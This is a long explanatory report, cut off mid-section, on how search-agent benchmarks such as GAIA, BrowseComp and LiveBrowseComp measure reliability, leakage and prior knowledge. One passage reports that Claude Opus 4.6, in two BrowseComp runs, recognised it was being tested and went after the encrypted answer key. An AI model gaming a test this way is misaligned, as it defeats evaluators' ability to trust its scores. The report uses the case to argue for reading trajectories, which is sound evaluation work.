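# Evaluating the Reliability of AI Search Agents in Open, High-Stakes Settings

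## What is an AI search agent, and what do its benchmarks measure?

An AI search agent is a language model that repeatedly searches the web, reads the results, sometimes hundreds of pages, and decides when to answer. An ordinary search engine returns a list of links for the person to read, while a chatbot without search answers from what it learned in training, which stops at some date. People ask search agents about everyday matters such as train times, and also about medicines, tenancy disputes and pensions.

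Developers compare these agents mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. An agent's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Two of the best-known benchmarks are GAIA, from 2023, and BrowseComp, from 2025. By September 2026 the best agents were answering more than 90% of BrowseComp's questions, most of which human searchers fail to answer. The kind of questions and the way testers mark the answers determine how much such a score should reassure someone with a medical or legal decision to make.

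### How the agent works

Suppose a parent asks, "Is there a recall on my child's car seat?" and gives the brand and model. The language model first writes a short plan to find the safety regulator's list of recalls, the manufacturer's notice if there is one, and the production dates that any recall covers. Then it writes a search query in an agreed format, perhaps the brand and model followed by "recall". The model can't access the web directly, so ordinary software around it, which developers call the harness, runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model works from next.

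Those first results are snippets, each giving a page's title, its address and a line or two of its text. From these the model picks pages to open, such as a two-year-old news story and the regulator's notice, and the harness fetches them in full. The model then compares what it has with what the plan called for. The notice covers only seats made in certain months, and the parent gave no production date. The model can search again for where the manufacturer prints the date, send the parent a question, or stop. When it stops, it writes that there is a recall, that it applies to seats made between two specified dates, and that the production date is on the label under the seat.

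An agent's trajectory is the full record of its searches, page visits, intermediate reasoning and answer. In a worse trajectory, the agent might have stopped at the news story, which was about a different seat with a similar name, and confidently answered "no". The parent sees one sentence either way, so they would have trouble telling the two trajectories apart.

In benchmark tests, the loop can run for a very long time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes a BrowseComp set-up with web search, page fetching and code execution that allowed up to ten million tokens (word fragments) per question. The model can hold about one million tokens at once, so the harness condensed the record each time it reached 200,000. OpenAI's launch page for its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, notes that each such summary can lose details in long coding sessions, such as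 why an attempted fix failed. A search agent could similarly lose the reason for ruling out a candidate answer. Anthropic also ran teams of five or ten copies of the model, which worked on the same question at the same time and sent each other messages.

A deep research agent runs the same loop but produces a long report with citations. The parent might ask it to compare the safety records of every seat under a certain price. Such reports need a different kind of grading because there is no single correct answer, one claim among a hundred may be wrong, and a citation may point to a page that does not support the sentence it follows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real users' queries, in which graders mark each report against expert-written criteria.

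### GAIA: easy for people, tedious to do

By 2023 language models were doing well on tests that most people would fail, such as law exams. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) instead contains 466 questions that are simple for a person to understand but take several careful steps to answer. One of the easiest is to find the enrolment figure (90) listed on the US National Institutes of Health website for a particular 2018 clinical trial. One of the hardest starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent must identify the smaller figure, find that person's astronaut group, and report which member of the group spent the least time in space and how many minutes that was. The questions are divided into three levels by the number of steps and tools that the human question-writers needed to answer them.

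Most of the work went into ensuring that each question had exactly one right answer. A writer started from a source unlikely to disappear, such as a Wikipedia page, and recorded the answer and the steps taken to reach it. Two other people then answered the question independently, and it passed if all three answers matched. Only 68% of the questions passed as first written, and the team repaired or dropped the rest. Each question took about two hours of work.

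Marking, by contrast, takes almost no work. The prompt requires the agent to finish with a number, a few words or a list in a set format, and a script checks the answer against the key, with some allowance for formatting but no partial credit. In 2023, people scored 92% on GAIA and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested a range of models on GAIA's 165 public questions and reported 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.

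Mialon and colleagues acknowledge three limits of GAIA's design. It does not grade the steps an agent takes, so a right answer reached by a bad route earns full marks. All the questions are in English. Some also read unnaturally, because the writers added details until only one answer was possible. Mialon and colleagues write that a real user would ask an under-specified question, and a useful assistant would respond by citing its sources or going with the most trustworthy one. They left this out because it is difficult to mark. This third limit matters most when using a GAIA score to predict everyday performance, because the added detail that makes the questions easy to mark also makes them unlike ordinary requests.

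### BrowseComp: hard to find, easy to check

BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in April 2025, also uses short answers, but its 1,266 questions are not meant to be easy for people. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes how the question writers worked backwards, first picking an object (a person, place, or thing) and then choosing a set of properties that together identify it.

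A question's answer can be hard to find but easy to check. For example, a question writer might choose a forgotten novel and describe it only by the size of its author's home town, the decade it came out and a prize its translator later won. Someone who knows the title can confirm these details by visiting three or four pages. But someone with only the clues has thousands of novels to consider, and no search engine indexes translators' prizes by the size of the author's home town.

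Writers also had to show that their questions had no shortcut. *LakeQA* (2026) reports that they checked that up to five simple searches did not turn up the answer, and that the strong models of the time, including OpenAI's deep research agent, failed. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions. The resulting questions are very hard for people. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), human searchers who could use only web search, and had to work for at least two hours before giving up, solved about 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried.

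A question writer who works backwards from an answer knows that it fits the clues, but cannot easily know that nothing else does. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which reviewed the questions to build a version with a fixed set of documents, found some that had several valid answers and some that were wrong. One question described an author who later went back to acting, but the author and the actor were two different people with the same name. Another 42 questions depended on distances from Google Maps, so they tested something other than reading web pages. An agent can therefore give a correct answer and be marked wrong, so nobody should expect a perfect score.

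BrowseComp also has a less obvious limit, which is that its questions contain the clues needed to check an answer. The agent can compare a candidate answer with each clue and, if all of them fit, stop with good reason. The parent's question about the car seat includes no details that the agent could use to confirm that it had opened the right notice, or to find out whether a newer one existed. BrowseComp measures how well an agent finds a well-hidden fact that it will be able to recognise. This is a useful skill, and current models are much better at it than most people.

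### The scores in 2026

BrowseComp scores rose quickly during 2026. The earliest figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic lowered them slightly in March, after a better detection method caught answers the model had reached by unintended routes. R&D World (2026) collected the June figures from the developers' documents. The most recent figures come from OpenAI's comparison table for GPT-6 Astra, which launched on 3 September, as Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

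| Model | One agent | Team of agents | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | Anthropic, February, corrected in March |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | – | R&D World, June |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | R&D World, June |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | – | OpenAI, September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | – | OpenAI, September |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | 93.6% | OpenAI, September (one agent); Anthropic, July (team of ten, pre-release configuration) |
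| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | – | OpenAI, September |

The order of the top three single agents is weak evidence of which is best. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are 1.1 points apart, or about 14 of the 1,266 questions. If we treat the questions as a random sample of similar questions, the choice of questions alone gives a score near 91% a standard error of about 0.8 points. An unknown number of the answer keys are also wrong. The rise in scores since February is much too large for either sampling error or faulty answer keys to explain.

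These scores also reflect favourable conditions. OpenAI reports the best result at any effort setting, and says that its research environment may give slightly different output from the ChatGPT that customers use. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with an effort setting that it had not released. BrowseComp may also be falling out of use. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, the search section covers DRACO and a general knowledge exam but not BrowseComp.

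### From a score to a decision

GAIA and BrowseComp both consist of closed tasks. A closed task is fully stated and has a known correct answer that a tester can mark the result against, such as "How many seats did this recall cover, according to the regulator's website?" A question like "Is our car seat all right?" belongs to an open environment, where requests may be incomplete, sources change or conflict, and no answer key exists. The distinction is not absolute, since agents taking GAIA browse the live web, where a page can change after someone has written a question about it. GAIA uses sources chosen for their stability to avoid this problem.

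Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs, and how bad its errors are. Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ in reliability. For example, both could score 90% on the same ten questions, each asked many times, if one agent always fails the same question, about tax, and the other fails every question one time in ten. The first agent's users can learn to take their tax questions elsewhere, but the second agent's errors follow no pattern that would help its users avoid them.

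Accuracy also ignores how much harm each error does. If p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities of different kinds of error, and c₁, c₂, … are the harm each would do, then the expected harm from relying on the agent is p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … A benchmark score is one minus the sum of the p's for the benchmark's own questions, and leaves out the c's. A marking script would count wrongly telling the parent that there is a recall the same as wrongly telling them that there is none, although the first error leads to an unnecessary phone call and the second could do much more harm.

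A decision is high-stakes when an error would be severe, hard to reverse or hard to notice. A wrong drug dose is severe, and a missed filing deadline may be impossible to undo. The error with the recalled car seat is hard to notice because the seat looks and works the same every day until a crash. The stakes depend on the decision rather than the topic, so a question about chemotherapy may be low-stakes for a student writing an essay but very high-stakes for a patient.

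Mialon and colleagues point out that a system with a 1% error rate scores almost the same as one that makes no errors, but only the first needs a person to check its work. An agent that misses 8.5% of BrowseComp questions clearly needs checking. BrowseComp answers are designed to be easy to check, but checking the answer to an open question can mean doing the research again.

The inference that buyers and users are tempted to make runs from "this agent answers most benchmark questions" to "I can rely on it for this decision". For that to hold, quite a lot has to be true:

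- The agent earned its score by searching, and did not already know the answers or come across leaked ones.
- The user's request is as complete as a benchmark question, or the agent notices what is missing.
- Skill at finding one short answer carries over to a report with many claims.
- The agent would do as well on a second run, or with the question in other words.
- When the evidence is too thin the agent says so, although a benchmark that counts only right answers gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong guess.
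- Nobody has written the relevant web pages to mislead it.
- Right answers come from sound trajectories, so that they are likely to keep coming when the questions change.
- The product that the user has is close enough to the system that the developer tested.
- The person reading the answer can tell when to doubt it, and does.
- The errors that remain are rare enough, and mild enough, for the decision at hand.

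## Do high benchmark scores show that an agent can search?

An agent can answer a BrowseComp question correctly without doing the intended search. It may find a page that gives the benchmark's answer, or its language model may reproduce the answer from training data. Neither would help the parent with the car seat, because nobody has posted an answer key for that question, and if the regulator announced the recall last week, the announcement can't be in the model's training data.

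Leaked answers are common on old, widely copied benchmarks but explain very little of the top BrowseComp scores. Prior knowledge explains more, although it is hard to say how much.

### Leaked answers

Search-time contamination happens when an agent finds a benchmark's questions or answers on the web during a test. Researchers publish benchmarks on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and people copy the questions to forums, revision sites and papers, where search engines index them. Opening a page that answers the question is fine in everyday use, but in a test it lets the agent skip the work that the question was supposed to require.

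Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three types, each with its own method of detection:

- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include an address that points to a benchmark, such as a dataset page or a site of exam questions. The agent may never open it. A script detects this by matching addresses against a list of known patterns.
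- Question-context leakage: the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording, or the article that the question came from, but not the answer. A script finds the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the length of the question.
- Explicit answer leakage: the page contains both the question and its answer. Matching text can't settle this, so an LLM judge (a language model used to grade another model's output) reads the page and decides.

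The judge was fairly accurate. On one benchmark, where people labelled the leaks, it caught 83.3% of them and raised no false alarms. On another, people checked only the cases it flagged and agreed with about 95% of them. Its counts are therefore more likely too low than too high.

Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose trajectories they could read in full, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older and widely copied set, the agent retrieved the answer along with the question for 507 of 2,089 questions, or nearly a quarter. This kind of leakage was much rarer on the newer MedXpertQA, where it affected 23 of 2,450 questions. The agent usually used the answers it found, and got about 95% of the leaked MedMCQA questions right. In one trajectory from another set, it found the answer on the homework site Chegg and dropped its line of reasoning.

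Wang and colleagues say this raised scores by up to 4%. That figure matches their result on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The agent answered 24.8% of all 149 correctly, but only 20.8% of the 77 for which no benchmark page had appeared in its search results. However, the answer itself leaked for only three of the 149 questions. The agent got those three right, and missing them all would have lowered its score by only two points. At least half of the four-point gap must therefore have some other cause, and with so few questions it could be chance.

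Wang and colleagues also assume that questions with and without leaks are equally hard, which may not be true. Agents search for longer on hard questions, and every extra search is another chance for a benchmark page to appear. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 86.1% on questions where benchmark pages appeared and 90.2% on the rest. Leaks are unlikely to have lowered the score by four points, so the leaked questions were probably harder. If so, comparing the two groups can hide score inflation as well as exaggerate it.

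A leak also makes little difference if the model would have been right anyway. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 questions in MedQA, another medical set. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it. Another product, Valyu, had no leaks on the same questions, perhaps because it draws on selected sources such as the PubMed database of medical papers. But Valyu's leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

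### Blocking the leaks and running the test again

A better way to measure inflation is to block the leaks and give the agent the same questions again, which avoids assuming that two groups of questions are equally hard. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe for training and testing search agents, did this on BrowseComp with five open models. Its leak detector flags searches and page requests aimed at benchmark sites, then an LLM judge checks whether the returned text closely matches the question.

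| Model | Share of runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs, before and after blocking | Overall accuracy, before and after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |

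Four of the five models lost less than three points. Agents-A1 lost 5.1, and its gap behind Apodex-mini grew from less than one point to almost six. Agents-A1 still answered nearly half of its leaked questions correctly once it had to find the answers elsewhere. Some of its losses would probably have happened without any blocking, because agents don't get the same questions right every time. However, the filter works from known sites and benchmark names, so it would miss a copy of a question on an ordinary forum page. Pang and colleagues were also presenting a rival model, so they stood to gain from showing that others' scores were too high.

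The most discussed case led to the March 2026 correction to Claude Opus 4.6's scores. Anthropic's improved detector flagged leaks in multi-agent runs on 11 questions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. Losing three questions out of 1,266 lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic made similar corrections in its system card for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The larger correction lowered the single-agent score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

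In two of the Opus 4.6 runs, the model inferred that it was taking a test and then obtained the answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. Two questions can't move the score by more than 0.16 points, but these runs show a weakness in how testers guard against leaks. A list of blocked sites works well enough when an agent comes across an answer while doing the task, but it is much less reliable when the agent abandons the task to look for the answer key. Testers therefore also have to read the trajectories.

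Anthropic's correction covers only the leaks that its first detector missed and a later one found. But even if another ten leaked answers went unnoticed for every one the correction removed, the true score would still be about 84%. Leakage matters when two models are a point or two apart, or when a benchmark has been online for years, but it can't be the main reason agents now do so well on BrowseComp.

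### Answers the model already knew

Prior knowledge is harder to deal with because there is no leaked page to block. *LiveBrowseComp* tests for it with three diagnostics, each of which changes or traces the role of search in an agent's answers.

The simplest way to check whether a benchmark score reflects search ability is to take away the agent's search tools. Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions the agent's model answers correctly without them. On BrowseComp, a benchmark intended to require long searches, the closed-book accuracy of the six models tested ranged from 20.4% to 44.5%, with MiniMax M2.5 scoring highest.

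The researchers gave each model four attempts at each question and counted the question as answered if any attempt was right. The prompt also told the model to make its best guess when unsure. If a model gets 44.5% of questions right at least once in four tries, its average accuracy on a single try could be as low as 11.1% (one success in four on each of those questions) or as high as 44.5%. So we shouldn't subtract 44.5% from an ordinary BrowseComp score and attribute the remainder to search.

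Other teams have measured closed-book accuracy more directly. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions in a single turn with no web access, while a group of much smaller open models averaged 1.5%. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 80 questions originally from BrowseComp, with and without search tools. It answered 42 correctly (52.5%) without the tools and 68 (85%) with them.

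Search therefore contributed substantially, since the model got at least 26 of those 80 questions right only when it could search. We can't tell how many of the other 42 it would have found by searching if it had not known them. With 80 questions and one run each, the closed-book figure also has a standard error of over five percentage points. Models may also be unusually likely to know the answers to these questions, because CMASS includes only questions whose facts appear in ClimbMix, a huge collection of web documents assembled for training language models.

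None of this implies that the models have memorised the answer key, though a closed-book test can't rule that out. A model trained on a lot of text about minor novelists may recognise the forgotten novel from its clues, just as a well-read person might. This ability is useful, but it isn't the one the benchmark claims to measure, and it fails when a question concerns something obscure or new.

### Taking away the evidence

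For the second diagnostic, *LiveBrowseComp* let agents search but removed every document that supported the right answer. This was possible because BrowseComp-Plus, the version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, labels the documents that contain the evidence for each question. The remaining documents were either irrelevant or "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't lead to the answer.

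The agents did far worse than they had with no tools, even though they could still fall back on their prior knowledge. Average accuracy across six models, again with four attempts per question, fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5, the strongest model without tools, scored 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%.

The researchers think that agents mostly come up with an answer first and then search for confirmation. When agents find none, they abandon the right answer and follow the misleading documents. The researchers argue that a robust agent would discount the unhelpful results and keep its plausible answer.

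It isn't obvious that an agent should answer from memory when its search finds no support, at least when the stakes are high. If the model vaguely remembers that a car seat is safe but can find no page that says so, the parent would be better off hearing that the search failed. The scores don't separate an agent that swapped a right answer for a wrong one from an agent that declined to give an unsupported answer, which may not be a failure at all. Some of the 20-point fall may also come from differences in the prompts. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to a candidate that fitted most of the clues, while the default search prompt asked them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. The test does establish that access to a search tool can make an agent's answers less accurate when the evidence isn't there to find.

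### Where the queries come from

The third diagnostic in *LiveBrowseComp* uses the trajectories to trace where the key information in each search query first appeared. If an agent searches for a novelist whom none of its retrieved pages has mentioned, the name must have come from the model. Such queries made up more than half of the total for every model examined, and over 60% in the later rounds of a search.

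The study also found that after an agent retrieved a document that supported the answer, the evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The rates ranged from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2.

The second result is more worrying than the first. Skilled human searchers also start from hunches, and a query built on a good guess may be the quickest way to an answer. A guess causes trouble only when the agent keeps it after reading evidence against it. Overlooking the right document after retrieving it is a failure that better guessing would not fix. However, the three-round cut-off misses any evidence that an agent returns to later, so the true rates of use are probably somewhat higher.

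### Questions about the last 90 days

The same researchers then built LiveBrowseComp, a benchmark that models could not answer from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from regularly updated databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. The researchers filtered out widely reported events because a model might pick those up quickly through later training. One question asks for the title of a short film released in March 2026, given the names of its two production companies and its theme of searching for a home.

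Checkers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones and dropped any question that someone could answer without recent information. They also dropped a question if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes. The filtering worked, since every model scored below 2% without tools.

With search tools, the 11 models tested scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on LiveBrowseComp, compared with between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp. The benchmark's paper describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the individual drops range from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0 and average just under 29.

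To test whether the new questions were harder, the researchers gave them to the human searchers who had solved about 30% of their BrowseComp questions. These searchers, none of whom had written any of the new questions, solved 31% of them in similar amounts of time. The researchers conclude that the models scored lower because they could no longer rely on prior knowledge, not because the questions were harder.

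This is good evidence but not conclusive, because questions can be equally hard for people but not for agents. The agents also all used one commercial search service, which the researchers acknowledge may cover recent and obscure pages poorly. The set-up made a big difference to scores too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 38.3% in the original test, which did not let agents summarise their earlier work when their context window filled up, and 48.1% when Pang and colleagues ran it in their own harness. That difference of almost ten points is large compared with the model's 23-point drop from its BrowseComp score.

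The Glasseek project's own small model, Glasseeker-9B, scored 61.6% on BrowseComp but 31.3% on LiveBrowseComp, a drop of 30 points. It probably can't answer many BrowseComp questions from memory, because the open models that averaged 1.5% closed-book were built on a larger model from the same family. If a model that can answer so few questions from memory drops as much as one that can answer many, remembered answers can't account for the whole drop. Partial knowledge may explain some of it, since a model can recognise a promising candidate without being able to name the answer unaided. Poor coverage of recent pages may also contribute. The experiments so far don't separate these two possible causes.

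The order of the models changed less than the scores did. The correlation between the BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp rankings was 0.74, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese-language counterpart. The same three models came top on both BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, but some lower-ranked models moved a lot. DeepSeek v3.2, for example, rose from last place to sixth. A buyer could therefore use BrowseComp to draw up a shortlist, but should not expect an agent to find last month's facts nearly as often as its BrowseComp score suggests.

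### What a fixed set of documents gains and loses

On the live web, pages and search rankings change, so two agents tested a month apart don't take quite the same test. *BrowseComp-Plus* avoids this by having every agent search the same 100,195 stored documents. To build it, the team gave OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked it to find supporting pages. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking that the pages supported every clue. The team kept 830 of the 1,266 original questions and dropped the rest, mainly because o3 or the students could not assemble the evidence or because a page would not download.

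A tester who controls the documents an agent searches can keep answer keys out of them and change one part of the system at a time. In one such test, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of questions correctly with a traditional search engine that matches keywords, and 70.1% with one that matches by meaning. The same change raised the older GPT-4.1 from 14.6% to 35.4%. GPT-4.1 got 93.5% right when it was given all the evidence documents, so its errors came almost entirely from failing to find them.

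In *Self-Evolving Search Index*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) changed only the index, the entries that a search engine uses to match documents to queries. With the same model, documents and keyword search method, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 58.9%. A change of this size shows how much BrowseComp scores depend on the search engine, though we tend to attribute them to the model. A company that buys access to a model and connects it to its own search tool should not assume that the combination will match the developer's score.

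The main loss is realism, because a hundred thousand documents is tiny compared with the web, and *BrowseComp-Plus* collected all of them by searching for material related to the questions. When *BrowseComp-Plus* expanded the collection to almost 9.8 million documents, the ranking of search methods and agents stayed much the same. But it tested only two agents this way, and neither had scored above 11% before the expansion, so the result provides little evidence of how strong agents would perform.

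Researchers have since moved to larger collections that weren't built around the questions. ClimbMix, which Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues use, has 553 million documents. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on 232 questions derived from BrowseComp, using a 1 November 2023 snapshot of six million Wikipedia articles. An agent can evidently still score well on a very large collection, since GPT-6.1 Sol reached its 85% on the ClimbMix questions with a plain keyword search engine. However, the documents it retrieved supported only about three-quarters of the reasoning steps the questions required. It must have relied partly on memory or guesswork for some of its correct answers, unless it found supporting documents that the team's labels missed.

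Freezing the document collection doesn't stop models from relying on prior knowledge, because the questions still come from BrowseComp and the models still know many of the answers. A frozen collection also can't show whether an agent notices that a page is out of date, or that a regulator has extended a recall since the first notice. Simulated webs can reproduce some of these changes over time.

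### Which of these tests an evaluator can reuse

The closed-book test is the easiest to repeat. An evaluator, such as a hospital with 200 questions of its own, only has to ask the same questions again with the search tools turned off. Both runs should allow the same number of attempts and give the same instructions about guessing. Comparing the runs question by question shows how many questions the agent gets right only with search, which is more informative than the difference between the two averages.

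A full check for leaks requires the agent's trajectories. Wang and colleagues found that commercial deep research products typically provide only a finished report and a list of web addresses. These are enough to spot some leaks, but not to see what the agent did with them. Where full records are available, the evaluator can block the leaked pages and rerun the affected questions, as Pang and colleagues did. Rerunning the same questions without the block would show how many answers change by chance. Questions that the hospital wrote itself and never put online should not have this problem.

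Tracing where queries come from also requires full trajectories, including the model's intermediate reasoning. The evidence-removal test requires labeled documents, so most people would have to run it on BrowseComp-Plus. On the live web, an evaluator could block the pages known to contain an answer but couldn't be sure that no other page repeated it. Either way, it would be sensible to count "I couldn't find this" separately from a wrong answer, which the original experiment did not do.

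Fresh questions come closest to the parent's situation but take the most work. LiveBrowseComp needed trained writers, three independent checkers for each question and a fourth person to compare their findings. A smaller set is feasible for a single subject. Someone testing an agent on product safety could write questions from the past month's recall notices, check that no earlier page reveals the answers, and confirm that the model scores close to zero without search. The set won't stay useful for long, though, because next year's models may have been trained on the notices.

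## What do real requests contain that benchmark questions leave out?

The questions in GAIA, BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp are complete, and each has one short answer that a careful searcher can find on the web. Real requests often lack one of these properties. The parent may leave out the car seat's production date, a nursery may want a list of every recall affecting the seats it owns, and the pages an agent finds may be too few or out of date. Researchers have built benchmarks for each of these difficulties. Agents score much lower on them than on BrowseComp, although many published results come from models that are several months to a year old.

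### Vague and mistaken requests

People often learn what they should have asked only after reading an unhelpful answer. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), three junior researchers used a deep research agent called DR Tulu in their own work for two weeks, rewriting each question until the answer satisfied them. For 176 of the 203 questions they rewrote, the final version contained information that the first had lacked, such as a time period, a technical term or the criteria for a comparison. The sample includes only questions that failed the first time, so we can't use it to estimate how common vague questions are overall.

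Wen and colleagues then removed such details from benchmark questions and graded the agents' answers against the original questions. On the ResearchQA benchmark, DR Tulu's average score fell from 0.79 to 0.29 out of 1 when they removed all of these details. Some loss was unavoidable, because no agent can know what a user left out. One question originally asked about using the drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, the agent wrote largely about patients coughing up blood.

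The vaguer questions did not make the citations measurably worse, so a user who checked the citations would not discover that the report had answered a different question. The agents also rarely asked what the user meant. On the vaguest versions of the questions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the benchmark, and the other two agents asked in 2% or fewer.

In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) built DiscoBench to test whether agents notice that they need to ask. Its 211 questions, mainly in Chinese, contain 463 deliberate flaws. The team took complete multi-step questions and replaced identifying details with false ones or with ones that fit several candidates. One question originally named the prize that a game from the Chongqing studio Pathea had won. The rewritten version says only that the game won an award, which is true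 of two Pathea games. An agent that picks the wrong game can still find a publisher for the next step, and nothing in its later searches reveals the mistake.

During the test, another language model plays the user and supplies the missing detail if the agent asks a suitable question. The best agent, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. When five of the models received the original, unambiguous questions, their accuracy rose by 26.8 to 40.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved the most, from 40.8% to 81.0%, so ambiguity accounts for about two-thirds of its errors. Warning the agents that a request might be ambiguous helped much less, raising the average accuracy of ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%.

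Extra searching did not make up for failing to ask. Tao and colleagues compared what nine models did at 146 ambiguous steps that all of them had reached:

| What the agent did | Steps it got right, averaged over the models |
|---|---|
| Made up to three searches, then guessed | 56.5% |
| Made more than three searches, then guessed | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |

Tao and colleagues think that an agent which keeps searching has often already found several candidates and can't choose between them. Reading more pages won't help, because only the user knows which one they meant. This is plausible, but the agents chose how long to search, and they probably searched longer at the harder steps. That alone could explain a gap of less than five points between the two kinds of guessing.

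The advantage of asking is much larger and holds for every model, though real users would probably be less helpful than the simulated one. Tao and colleagues designed each ambiguity so that a single clue would resolve it, and the simulated user always had that clue. A parent asked for a production date may not know it, or even know that the seat has a label.

### Requests for a complete list

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 900 questions that tests whether an agent can find everything that fits a description. One example is to list all countries with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. On BrowseComp, an agent can stop once a candidate fits all the clues, but here it also has to decide whether any countries are still missing from its list.

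An agent can miss items by stopping too early or include items that don't belong by searching too broadly. Gupta and colleagues measure these errors with precision (P), the share of the agent's items that are correct, and recall (R), the share of the correct items that the agent found. They combine the two in the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose ten of the nursery's seats have been recalled. An agent that lists eight of them and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 score of 0.89. Another agent lists all ten, plus two safe seats, and scores 0.91. The scores are almost equal, but the first agent's error leaves two dangerous seats in use, while the second's wastes a little of the nursery's time.

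The top system, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, had an average F1 score of 81.9% but gave exactly the right list only 66.1% of the time. Another 10.3% of its answers contained every correct item along with some wrong ones, and 10.0% contained nothing correct. The remaining answers, roughly 13.6%, were missing at least one item. Incomplete lists are particularly awkward for users because nothing on the page shows that items are missing.

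Google built the benchmark and its subsidiary Kaggle ran the tests, but the agent's lead over GPT-5 Pro, which got 65.2% exactly right, is well within the margin of error anyway. It is also unclear how many failures came from poor decisions about when to stop. In one case, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that apparently held all the data, but could not open it and gave up. Gupta and colleagues grade only the final list, so their scores don't distinguish a technical failure like this from a misjudgement about whether the list was complete.

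### Unfamiliar facts and thin evidence

Mind-ParaWorld shows more clearly how agents decide when to stop searching, because its designers control every fact the agent can find. In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) used language models to invent future events involving real companies, celebrities and sports teams, then wrote 1,608 questions about them. One question is whether Manchester United or Borussia Dortmund will get more playing time out of the under-21 players they sign from each other over two seasons. Seven invented facts, including the players' birth dates and minutes played, determine the answer.

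A language model also stands in for the search engine. If a query asks for one specific fact, at least one of the four results contains it, but a query that bundles several facts together returns vague commentary. The agent therefore has to break the question into parts and look each one up.

When Chen and colleagues gave eight models all the facts and no search tool, the models answered between 67% and 91% of the questions correctly. MindWatcher 32B, the best agent that had to search for the facts, got 38.6% right, compared with 85.0% when it was given them all. On average, it found only 35% of the facts it needed. MindWatcher comes from the same team as the benchmark, but GPT-5 also scored low, at 33.2%.

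Some agents clearly stopped searching too soon. Qwen3-32B made about two searches per question, whether the question depended on at most five facts or more than ten. Each search can reveal at most one of the needed facts, so two searches could not have been enough for the harder questions.

For agents that kept searching, stopping too soon explains only part of their low scores. MindWatcher made twice as many searches on the hardest questions as on the easiest, but in its longest runs it found almost nothing new after about 16 searches. Instructions on writing single-fact queries raised MindWatcher's accuracy to as much as 47.5% and Qwen3-32B's from 18.4% to 27.2%. Ordinary search engines can often handle a query that combines several facts, so the low scores partly reflect an unusually strict search tool.

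An agent that stops with a third of the facts could say that it doesn't have enough evidence. Mind-ParaWorld gives no credit for this, unlike tests built around unanswerable questions. The benchmark's invented future will also become outdated. The 2026/27 football season has already begun, so newer models may know of real transfers that contradict the invented ones.

### Misleading pages and the user's own files

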